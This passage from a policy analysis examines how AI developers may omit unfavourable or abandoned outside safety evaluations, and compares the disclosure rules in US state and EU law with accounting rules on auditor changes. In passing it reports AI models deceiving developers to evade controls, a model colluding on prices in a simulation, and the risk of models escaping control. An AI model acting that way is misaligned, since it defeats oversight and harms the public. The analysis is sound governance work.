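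That last rule is clearest where results and trade secrets are separate, as with a model's score on a virology test and the method used to train the model. In METR's study of Anthropic, METR was examining how fast the models were improving, and the evidence for that result was also commercially sensitive. METR completed the AEF-1 checklist for the study. Following that standard did not prevent the removal of most of the key evidence, but the omission was clearly disclosed.

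### Criticism of AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman argued in December 2026 that AEF-1 makes evaluations that industry has already captured look independent. His main complaint is about conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none specifically about people who left such a company last month, recently finished consulting for it, or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

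Bak-Coleman found other gaps in AEF-1. It bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. Its specific questions can miss ties through siblings, friends and colleagues, as well as donors' investments in AI companies. It does not address how evaluators may be influenced by the hope of future access, which a developer can grant or refuse after seeing a report. He also objects that its 39 references are almost all about AI, and that it ignores a large body of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

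The complaint about employment is well founded, and asking about employment over the past few years would largely fix the problem. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts can cover what the checklist misses. For example, METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic even though it could answer "No" on simultaneous employment. But the general duty depends on the evaluator recognising the conflict, so a specific question would be more reliable.

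Bak-Coleman's broader claim of capture goes beyond his evidence. His examples show ties and gaps in the rules for disclosing them, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding because of a tie. People involved in the Forum had directed him to AEF-1 after his earlier post about its members. There is no known public reply to his criticism of the standard itself.

He does not discuss engagements that produce no report. None of the AEF-1 provisions that he and SecureBio describe requires an evaluator or a developer to disclose such an engagement. SecureBio's own practices don't either, because it discloses funding, access and redactions in public reports, which it publishes only where it considers disclosure appropriate. The public learned that Apollo had abandoned its test of Claude Opus 4.6 from a statement that Anthropic published.

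The open letter asks companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements and let embedded evaluators be open about their access and the terms of their work. An evaluator with those rights could announce that it had begun an assessment and stopped before finishing, but the letter does not ask that evaluators be required to do so.

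## What does the law require AI developers to report?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all regulate the largest AI developers, but none of them requires a developer to publish a list of the outside evaluations it has commissioned. The state laws require developers to publish a summary of results when they release a model. The EU's rules require them to give a regulator much fuller information, in confidence. A developer can also break more general laws by describing some results in a way that hides others.

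| Rule and start date | Must an outside evaluation take place? | Must the developer list every one? | Must it report an unfavourable or abandoned one? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Only if the developer's own safety framework promises one | No | Unfavourable results belong in the summary if the test was part of the framework's risk assessment; no rule for abandoned tests | The public |
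| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | As in California | No | As in California | The public |
| Illinois SB 315, January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | A yearly compliance audit, but no outside test of the model | No | As in California, plus a summary of the audit | The public |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2028 and 2029 | No | No | No | The audited company |
| EU Code of Practice, August 2025 | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | No, but they must report all relevant results | Yes, if there are results that bear on systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, with a short public summary |
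| EU AI Act, notified bodies, December 2027 | Only for a few biometric systems | The developer declares that it has not applied elsewhere | The notified body reports a refusal | Other notified bodies and a national authority |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The Act (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers companies that train "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its main reporting duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

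The Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any. The developer must follow its own framework, however. If it promises there to get an outside test for biological risks before every major release, skipping the test breaks the law, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

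The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day of release, either separately or as part of the system card. The report summarises the risk assessments made under the framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The Act does not define "extent" or require the evaluators' names. A sentence saying that outside experts helped to test for biological risks might be enough to comply.

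Suppose the evaluator in the pathogen case reports that the model gave dangerous help. If the test was part of the assessment under the framework, the developer would find it hard to defend leaving the finding out of its summary of results. If the developer commissioned the test separately, for example as research, it may not have to include the finding in the report. Because the developer writes the framework, it has much influence over whether a test counts as part of the assessment.

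The Act is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices in a simulated business would not qualify.

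The duty to publish begins when the developer makes the model available to others, and giving an evaluator access doesn't count. If a developer scraps an unreleased model because of an outside evaluation, it doesn't have to publish a report. If it uses the model internally, it must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

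An evaluation that finishes after release can also go unreported until the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes one such evaluation. In the summer of 2026, AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had made generally available a year earlier. The test ran in a secure computing environment that kept AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

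The parties announced the test and published the method, which was the test's purpose. AVERI took no payment, and there is no sign that the result was bad. But a very bad result could also have stayed private. Even if the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, Google would not have had to publish a new transparency report for a model it had already released.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are stricter than many of the contracts between developers and evaluators. However, leaving a finding out of a summary may not count as a redaction, so the developer might not have to disclose the omission.

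SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exclusion, developers would have to file a report almost every time a deception test worked. But the exclusion means that Apollo's findings on an early version of Claude Opus 4 would not have been reportable as an incident.

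The California State Assembly considered an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted text does not include them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the Act only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for evaluations missing from a developer's transparency report, because California's attorney general has no list of the developer's engagements with outside evaluators to compare the report with. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the notice that a listed American company files when it changes accountants.

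### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can leave out the same evaluations in both states. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act.

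New York's bill would originally have made large developers hire outside auditors to verify compliance and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators in both New York and California considered compulsory audits and dropped them.

Illinois requires annual independent audits under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this requirement as the Act's main step beyond the other two states' laws. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the provisions on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

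The auditor examines the company, and the Act doesn't require an outside test of each model. An auditor who reads the framework and the company's records could find that a promised test never took place, or that the transparency report omitted its result. But an auditor who checks only for compliance has less reason to look for an evaluation that the framework didn't require.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Such a summary could mention a withheld evaluation merely as a weakness in reporting procedures and omit the evaluator's findings.

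The rule on financial interests would bar some ties between evaluators and developers, such as shareholdings. But developers would still hire their own auditors, so they could choose lenient ones. This kind of audit is also new and has few settled standards, though better ones may emerge by 2028.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

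### Voluntary audits in California

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, will let the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the bill's text expressly does not require any developer to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

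The state must set the criteria by 1 January 2028. A designated organisation can charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance. It does not have to report how many audits it began, how many it finished or which companies did badly, so a developer could drop one organisation and hire another without the change appearing in the annual reports.

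SB 813 also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives developers a reason to obtain a favourable audit. A claimant's lawyers would also have reason to ask about any other audits, and a court could order the developer to hand them over.

AB 1405 regulates individual auditors and firms. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. A registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Auditors who break these rules can be removed from the registry.

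The job rule would cover a case like that of the METR evaluator who discussed employment with Anthropic during an assessment, if the work counted as an audit under the law. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company. The company decides whether to share it with anyone else, unless another law requires publication.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act itself lets developers do all the testing internally.

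The Code of Practice goes further, but it is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will be subject to the systemic-risk duties.

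Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

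Evaluators must also get adequate time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. That is far below the Code's figure, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its commitment, because the figure is an example and other evaluators tested the same model.

Signatories must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For an outside evaluation that went badly, the most important contents are:

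- all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators;
- the access and resources that the evaluators had, which the evaluators may instead describe to the AI Office directly;
- whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model.

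A developer would find it much harder to meet these requirements than California's by reporting selectively. If two evaluators reported that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens and a third did not, the developer would have to submit all three sets of results. If it rejected the two bad findings, it would have to explain how it had treated them in its decision. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

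A confidentiality exception applies to an evaluator's *report*, which the developer must supply only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluator keeps control over publication. The separate duty to supply all relevant *results* has no such exception, so a contract that makes the report secret should not prevent the AI Office from receiving the results.

It is less clear whether a developer must report an abandoned evaluation. Apollo made preliminary observations of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. A signatory in Anthropic's position would probably have to describe Apollo's access and any relevant results. If an evaluator left before it produced any results, or the developer replaced it before testing began, the AI Office might learn nothing about it. The developer has to explain why it chose the evaluators involved in the testing, but it doesn't have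 to list the ones it approached and rejected.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request information that it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It could ask a developer for every outside engagement on a model, with the date and reason each one ended, and the answer would supply much of the missing list. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, for at least ten years after release.

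The reporting deadline is a weakness because the detailed results and the evaluators' reports could arrive three weeks after customers start using the model. The AI Office may let a developer that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The developer must send an interim version without delay, but that version only has to include the company's reasons for releasing the model and any important changes in the wider risks.

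The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results at a high level. The public may therefore learn no more about an unfavourable evaluation than it would from a Californian transparency report.

The Code gives evaluators more freedom to publish if they receive access after a model's release. The developer can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release, when a bad result could still stop the release, have no equivalent right, so whether they can publish depends on their contracts.

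### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act directly addresses evaluator shopping in one small area. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated under EU law to certify that products meet legal requirements. Under Annex VII of the Act as adopted in 2024, a company applying for this certificate must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. The company therefore can't apply to several bodies at once and keep the most favourable answer.

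Article 45 requires a notified body to tell the other notified bodies and the national authority that supervises it about certificates it has refused, suspended, withdrawn or restricted. Bodies that assess the same types of system must also share relevant information about negative results. A company can still improve its system and try again, but the next body should know about the first refusal.

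Article 45 requires a body to give notice when it refuses a certificate, but it is less clear that the body must report an assessment if the company withdraws its application before a decision. A company that expected a refusal would therefore have a reason to withdraw early. A changed system might also count as a new application, which would make the declaration easier to sign. None of this information goes to the public.

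Very few systems fall under these rules. Of the high-risk uses on the Act's main list, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring, only biometrics can require a notified body. This category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or try to recognise their emotions. A developer of such a system can still assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the developer cannot choose its assessor.

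The certification rules for products such as medical devices also cover the AI in them. A general-purpose model like Claude or GPT-6 does not need a certificate from a notified body. The general rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the main list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

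### When a true statement misleads

A developer can break the law by what it says about one evaluation even if it has no duty to report another. Suppose three equally good evaluators test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens. Two report that it does, and one finds no such help. The developer's system card states that "an independent evaluator tested the model and found no serious biological risk" but doesn't mention the other two evaluations.

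The sentence is true, but using the numbers from the earlier worked example, a reader who believes there was one evaluator would put the probability of a hazard at 16%, while a reader who knew about all three would put it at 87%. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. Publishing nothing about outside testing would have been a pure omission, which the law usually treats more leniently.

California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The system card in the example would probably break this rule, because the reports it omits concern the same risk and outnumber the one it cites. The ban applies whether or not the evaluations were part of the developer's framework. New York's Act contains a similar ban that takes effect in January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

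The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This might apply if the developer repaired the model after the first two reports and the third evaluator tested the repaired version. Readers would still want to know the history, but the statement would describe the model they were going to use. A developer that left out the two reports only because it disagreed with them would have a weaker case, and would need to show that it had good reasons at the time.

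The ban covers all frontier developers, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

**Consumer law.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In the example, it would have to show that the safety claim was likely to affect customers' choice of model. This is easier to show for hospitals or schools than for people who want help with a recipe.

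Complete silence is harder to challenge under the FTC Act. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC ruled on a manufacturer's failure to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. It found the silence unfair, though not deceptive, because it led to serious injuries that farmers could not reasonably avoid. A developer that hid a dangerous fault in its model could face the same argument if the fault injured its customers. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first offence, whether the conduct was deceptive or unfair. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, though they can under some state laws.

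**Securities law.** Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers misleading statements to investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission can't support a private claim under this rule, even if another rule required the disclosure. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The company in that case stored heavy fuel oil and had not told shareholders how a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel could affect its business. The shareholders argued that the SEC required it to disclose such trends.

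This makes it safer for an AI developer to say nothing about outside evaluations than to cite only the clean one. An investor suing over the half-truth would still have to prove that the missing reports mattered to a reasonable investor, that the developer misled people knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor suing lost money as a result. The rule covers private share sales as well as stock-market trading, so a developer that shows the system card to investors in a funding round could be liable.

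Developers often phrase safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe the model is safe to release". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about how the company reached it. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, for example, may mislead investors if its own lawyers have advised the opposite. But the Court added that investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. A developer might not need to mention one cautious report among ten, but it probably would need to mention two adverse reports out of three on the same risk.

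A developer that did not disclose an evaluator's criticism could also cite *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), in which a federal appeals court ruled that a drug company could express optimism about a drug's approval without disclosing that the regulator had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The court reasoned in part that sophisticated investors know that drug companies and regulators have such discussions. But investors in AI companies have less reason to assume that evaluators have raised objections, because outside testing is newer and has no standard procedure.

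An AI developer that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the statement misleads investors or leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to include. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 therefore covers some pure omissions, and investors don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

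SEC rules require the company to describe the main risks to an investment, but no item specifically mentions AI evaluations. Two adverse reports would matter if they were likely to delay an important product or lead to expensive claims. Describing the danger as hypothetical might not be enough. In a case about Facebook, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that shareholders could sue over a warning that outsiders could misuse users' data, because the company allegedly knew that this had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without ruling on it. A developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned that evaluators "may" find dangerous capabilities when two already had.

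These duties are becoming relevant to the leading developers. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in August the Business Times had described OpenAI as heading for a public offering. Google's parent company and Meta already have public shareholders. But an evaluation that matters a great deal to public safety may have little effect on a company's share price, particularly if the company is large, so securities law will not require developers to disclose some of the reports that the public would most want to see.

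### How anyone would find out

All these rules depend on someone learning that the missing reports exist. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general about a violation of the Act, or punish them for doing so. In the example, a member of the developer's biology team who had read all three reports could tell the attorney general about them if they had reasonable cause to believe that the system card broke the law.

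The Act does not clearly protect the evaluator's staff, who work for a different employer and may know the most about an unfavourable or abandoned test. According to MultiState, New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE bill before passing it. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter told the European Commission that legal protections were still limited and recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel for reporting AI risks to the AI Office.

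### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so suppressing an auditor's report would not be illegal merely because it broke the accord.

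A public promise can still have legal effects. The FTC has long treated companies that break their published privacy promises as deceptive, and it could apply the same reasoning to a developer that advertised independent audits and then prevented the auditor from working independently. The case would be easier to make if the developer had promised something specific, such as publishing the auditor's conclusions within 30 days.

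Congress had passed no law requiring outside evaluations of AI models when the companies signed the accord. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A federal law could also weaken the existing rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws with a national standard that required no audits, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

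## How do accounting rules treat a company that consults several auditors?

A listed company in the United States that replaces its auditor must disclose the change within four business days, along with any serious disagreement with the old auditor. It must also disclose certain earlier advice from the new auditor. These rules make it harder to hide opinion shopping, which means seeking an auditor who will accept an accounting treatment that another auditor would not. But companies can still keep some consultations secret, and the rules depend on features of financial auditing that AI evaluation lacks.

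### Why companies seek a second view

Suppose a software company sells a five-year licence for $40 million and wants to count all of it as revenue this year. Its auditor thinks the company should count $8 million in each of the five years. The right treatment depends on details of the contract, such as whether the company has to keep updating the software, and competent accountants could disagree about them.

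The company may have a good reason to ask another firm. Its auditor might have misread the contract, or the other firm might have dealt with several like it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, recognises in *AS 6105*, its standard on such requests, that consultations often give companies information and insights they could not get elsewhere.

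The same request can also put pressure on the first auditor, which the company pays and can replace. When the finance chief mentions that a rival firm would accept the $40 million, the auditor risks losing the client if it keeps objecting. If it drops its objection, the company gets the treatment it wanted without changing auditors.

The rival firm may want to win the audit, which gives it a reason to agree with the company. It can also make an honest mistake, because it knows only what the company has told it. If management forgets to mention that the customer can cancel after a year and get most of its money back, the firm might approve a treatment it would otherwise have rejected.

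An outsider can rarely tell which of these is happening. The American rules therefore allow second opinions but are meant to ensure that the other accountant and the company's board know about them, as well as the public if the auditor changes.

### Disclosure when the auditor changes

American companies report important events on Form 8-K. Item 4.01 of the form covers a change of auditor, and Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K lists what the company has to disclose. The company must file within four business days of the auditor resigning, declining to stand for reappointment or being dismissed. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* points out that the company can't hold the news until its annual report, even if that report is due within days.

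According to *Down for the Account*, a 2015 Thomson Reuters guide for companies, the filing must state whether the auditor left or the company dismissed it, and whether the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, approved the change. The company must also disclose whether either of the auditor's last two reports was unfavourable or incomplete. This includes a disclaimer, in which an auditor declines to give an opinion, usually because it could not gather enough evidence.

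When an auditor leaves, the company must describe any serious disagreement with it over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The rule covers the last two financial years and the current year up to the auditor's departure. A disagreement counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been settled, so the company must disclose even disagreements it settled by giving way. The disagreement must also have been between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report, so a query from a junior auditor doesn't count.

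A company could try to avoid this duty by dismissing the auditor before a query became a disagreement. Item 304 therefore also covers "reportable events". These include the auditor telling the company that its internal controls (the checks that keep its accounts reliable) are inadequate, that the auditor can no longer rely on management's statements, or that the audit needs to expand significantly. The warning need not be in writing. SEC staff also treat an auditor's adverse opinion on internal controls as a reportable event.

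The rule aimed most directly at opinion shopping requires a company to disclose certain consultations with its new auditor. The company must report whether, in the same period, it asked that firm how to account for a specific transaction or what opinion the firm might give on the accounts. This applies if the firm wrote a report, or gave oral advice that the firm concluded was an important factor in the company's decision. The company must also report any consultation with the new firm about a disagreement or reportable event involving the old one. It must identify the issue, describe the new firm's view, and state whether it also consulted the old auditor and what the old auditor thought.

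The company doesn't have to give a reason for changing auditors, and Thomson Reuters notes that companies often leave it out. A company can therefore disclose a disagreement with its auditor and the auditor's dismissal in the same filing without saying that the disagreement led to the dismissal.

The company must ask its former auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the filing and, if not, where it disagrees. The company then publishes the letter. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, under SEC (2008) staff guidance. Companies usually show the former auditor a draft of the filing first, to avoid a public contradiction. This can correct mistakes before publication, but it also lets the two sides agree on bland wording.

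Regulators can also learn of an auditor's departure from the audit firm itself. If the company does not report the change on time, the firm must notify the SEC's chief accountant, according to an SEC (2025) page on the rules. The PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events* requires audit firms to report certain resignations and dismissals to the PCAOB within 30 days.

### What accountants must ask each other

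AS 6105 applies before any change of auditor. It covers an accountant, other than the company's current auditor, who writes a report for the company on how to treat a specific transaction or on what type of audit opinion the company might receive. It covers oral advice only if the accountant concludes that the company intends to use it as an important factor in its decision. The standard includes advice given in a pitch for new business.

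The accountant should consult the current auditor to learn all the relevant facts, such as whether management already disputes the auditor's view or whether the company treated a similar contract differently last year. In PCAOB standards, "should" means accountants must comply unless they can show that they achieved the same purpose another way.

But the accountant must first ask management for permission and ask it to authorise the auditor to answer fully. The standard gives no specific instructions for cases where management refuses. The finished report is normally only for the company's management and board, who may also give it to the auditor.

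AS 6105 also bars accountants from writing reports on hypothetical transactions. An accountant who doesn't know which company is involved can't find out whether that company's auditor has already rejected the accounting treatment. The rule makes it harder for a company to collect written opinions anonymously, but it can still discuss a hypothetical case over the phone.

If the company decides to change auditors, another standard applies. The PCAOB's *AS 2610* states that a new auditor should not finally accept the job until it has questioned the old one and considered the answers. Its questions must cover:

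- anything that bears on management's integrity;
- disagreements with management over accounting, auditing or similar matters;
- what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls;
- why the old auditor thinks the company is changing auditors;
- the company's dealings with related parties, and significant unusual transactions.

The old auditor should answer promptly and fully. If it holds something back, perhaps because of a possible lawsuit, it must tell the new auditor that its answer is limited. Here too, the company has to permit the old auditor to answer. If the company refuses, the new auditor should ask why and consider the refusal when deciding whether to take the job. A firm about to win a large contract has an obvious reason to accept a weak explanation, though it also risks taking on accounts that the last auditor wouldn't sign.

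The standard also covers an auditor that started an audit and never finished it, which is the accounting equivalent of an abandoned evaluation. The old and new auditors must keep what they hear from each other confidential, even if the new firm turns the job down, so the public may learn nothing from their conversation. The old auditor doesn't have to speak to every firm bidding for the audit. It can wait until the company has chosen one and that firm has provisionally accepted, so the losing bidders may never hear the old auditor's account.

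The PCAOB can punish firms that ignore these rules. Gridsum, a Beijing data analysis company, hired Marcum Asia in June 2018 to audit three years of accounts, then dismissed the firm before it finished the audit. Marcum Asia gave its draft working papers to the next auditor, Haoxin, without agreeing with Haoxin on how it could use them. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly* reports that Marcum Asia never communicated directly with anyone at Haoxin about the matter.

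Even if no auditor leaves, the PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012) requires an auditor to tell the audit committee of the company's directors about any disagreement with management, settled or not, that could be significant to the accounts or the audit report. An auditor that has a concern about a significant matter, and knows that management consulted another accountant about it, must give the committee its own view. It must also report serious difficulties, such as missing information or "an unreasonably brief time" to complete the audit. In accounting, a test as short as SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra might well have prompted such a report, but no equivalent rule requires an AI evaluator to report difficulties to a developer's directors.

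### International and British rules

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes an ethics code that accountancy bodies in many countries use. Section 321 covers second opinions for a company that is not already the accountant's client. It warns that the second accountant may have different facts from the first, or too little evidence. Suggested safeguards include speaking to the existing accountant with the client's permission, explaining the limits of the opinion, and giving the existing accountant a copy.

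The international code lists this conversation as one possible safeguard, so it is more flexible than AS 6105, but it is clearer about refusals. If the company won't let the two accountants talk, the second one must decide whether it may give the opinion at all. Neither text requires anyone to tell the public that the company asked for a second opinion.

British law gives the departing auditor a larger role. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor that leaves a "public interest company", a category that includes companies listed on the main market, must always send the company a statement of its reasons. Failing to do so is an offence. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to shareholders and others entitled to its accounts, or to ask a court to block its release. The court can block it if the auditor is using the statement to spread defamatory material needlessly.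 Otherwise the auditor also files the statement on the public register of companies.

In the United States, the company writes the account of a change of auditor and the auditor comments on it, but neither has to explain the change. In Britain, the auditor writes its own reasons for leaving, though it may keep them short if it fears a lawsuit or wants to seem easy to work with. It also can't report consultations it never heard about.

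### An invented case

Suppose the software company with the $40 million licence is American, is listed in New York, and uses the calendar year as its financial year.

On 2 March 2026 the company's auditor, Firm A, tells the finance chief that the company must spread the revenue over five years. On 9 March the finance chief phones a partner at Firm B, who listens to the terms and says that B would take the same view. The partner treats the call as a general chat and doesn't contact A. The company does not call B again.

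The company then approaches Firm C, which wants the audit. C asks to speak to A, as AS 6105 requires, and management agrees. C hears A's objections but isn't persuaded. On 16 March it sends the company a written report accepting the treatment. A now knows about C's advice and tells the audit committee why it still disagrees.

On Monday 23 March the committee dismisses A and chooses C. C questions A again, this time about management's integrity and the reasons for the change, and formally accepts the audit on 26 March. The company has until Friday 27 March to file its Form 8-K. If A's letter isn't ready by then, the company should file the letter within ten business days, by 10 April.

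| Fact | Who learns it |
|---|---|
| The company dismissed A on 23 March and hired C on 26 March | The public |
| A objected to the treatment of the licence | The public |
| C approved the treatment before the company hired it, and A had taken a different view | The public |
| Whether A thinks the filing is accurate | The public, from A's letter |
| What A thinks of management's integrity, and why it believes it lost the job | C, in confidence |
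| A's working papers | C, as far as the company and A allow |
| A's response to C's advice | The audit committee |
| B agreed with A | The finance chief and B |

The public record in this case is fairly good. An investor who reads the filing learns that the company replaced an auditor that objected with one that had already approved, and can infer why. But the filing omits that a third firm had sided with A, so the split appears to be one against one when it was two against one. If these firms had been the AI evaluators in the earlier worked example, knowing the third firm's view would have raised the probability of a hazard from 53% to 87%.

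B's advice stays hidden because the disclosure rule covers only earlier consultations with the firm the company hires. It would stay hidden even if B had written a report or the company had consulted ten firms like B. If B had followed AS 6105 and spoken to A, the audit committee, A and perhaps C could have learned of B's view, but the company still wouldn't have had to publish it.

Even less would have become public if A had given way after reading C's report on 16 March, whether because the report changed its mind or because it wanted to keep the client. The company would have kept its auditor and filed no Form 8-K about the matter. A would still have had to tell the audit committee about a significant disagreement, but investors would have seen only a clean audit report. The American rules therefore give a company shopping for a favorable opinion a reason to press its current auditor with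 the second opinion before switching auditors.

If the company were listed in London, A would have to explain in its own words why it had left. A would probably mention the licence and might mention C, but it could not mention B's phone call because it never knew about the call.

### Does opinion shopping work?

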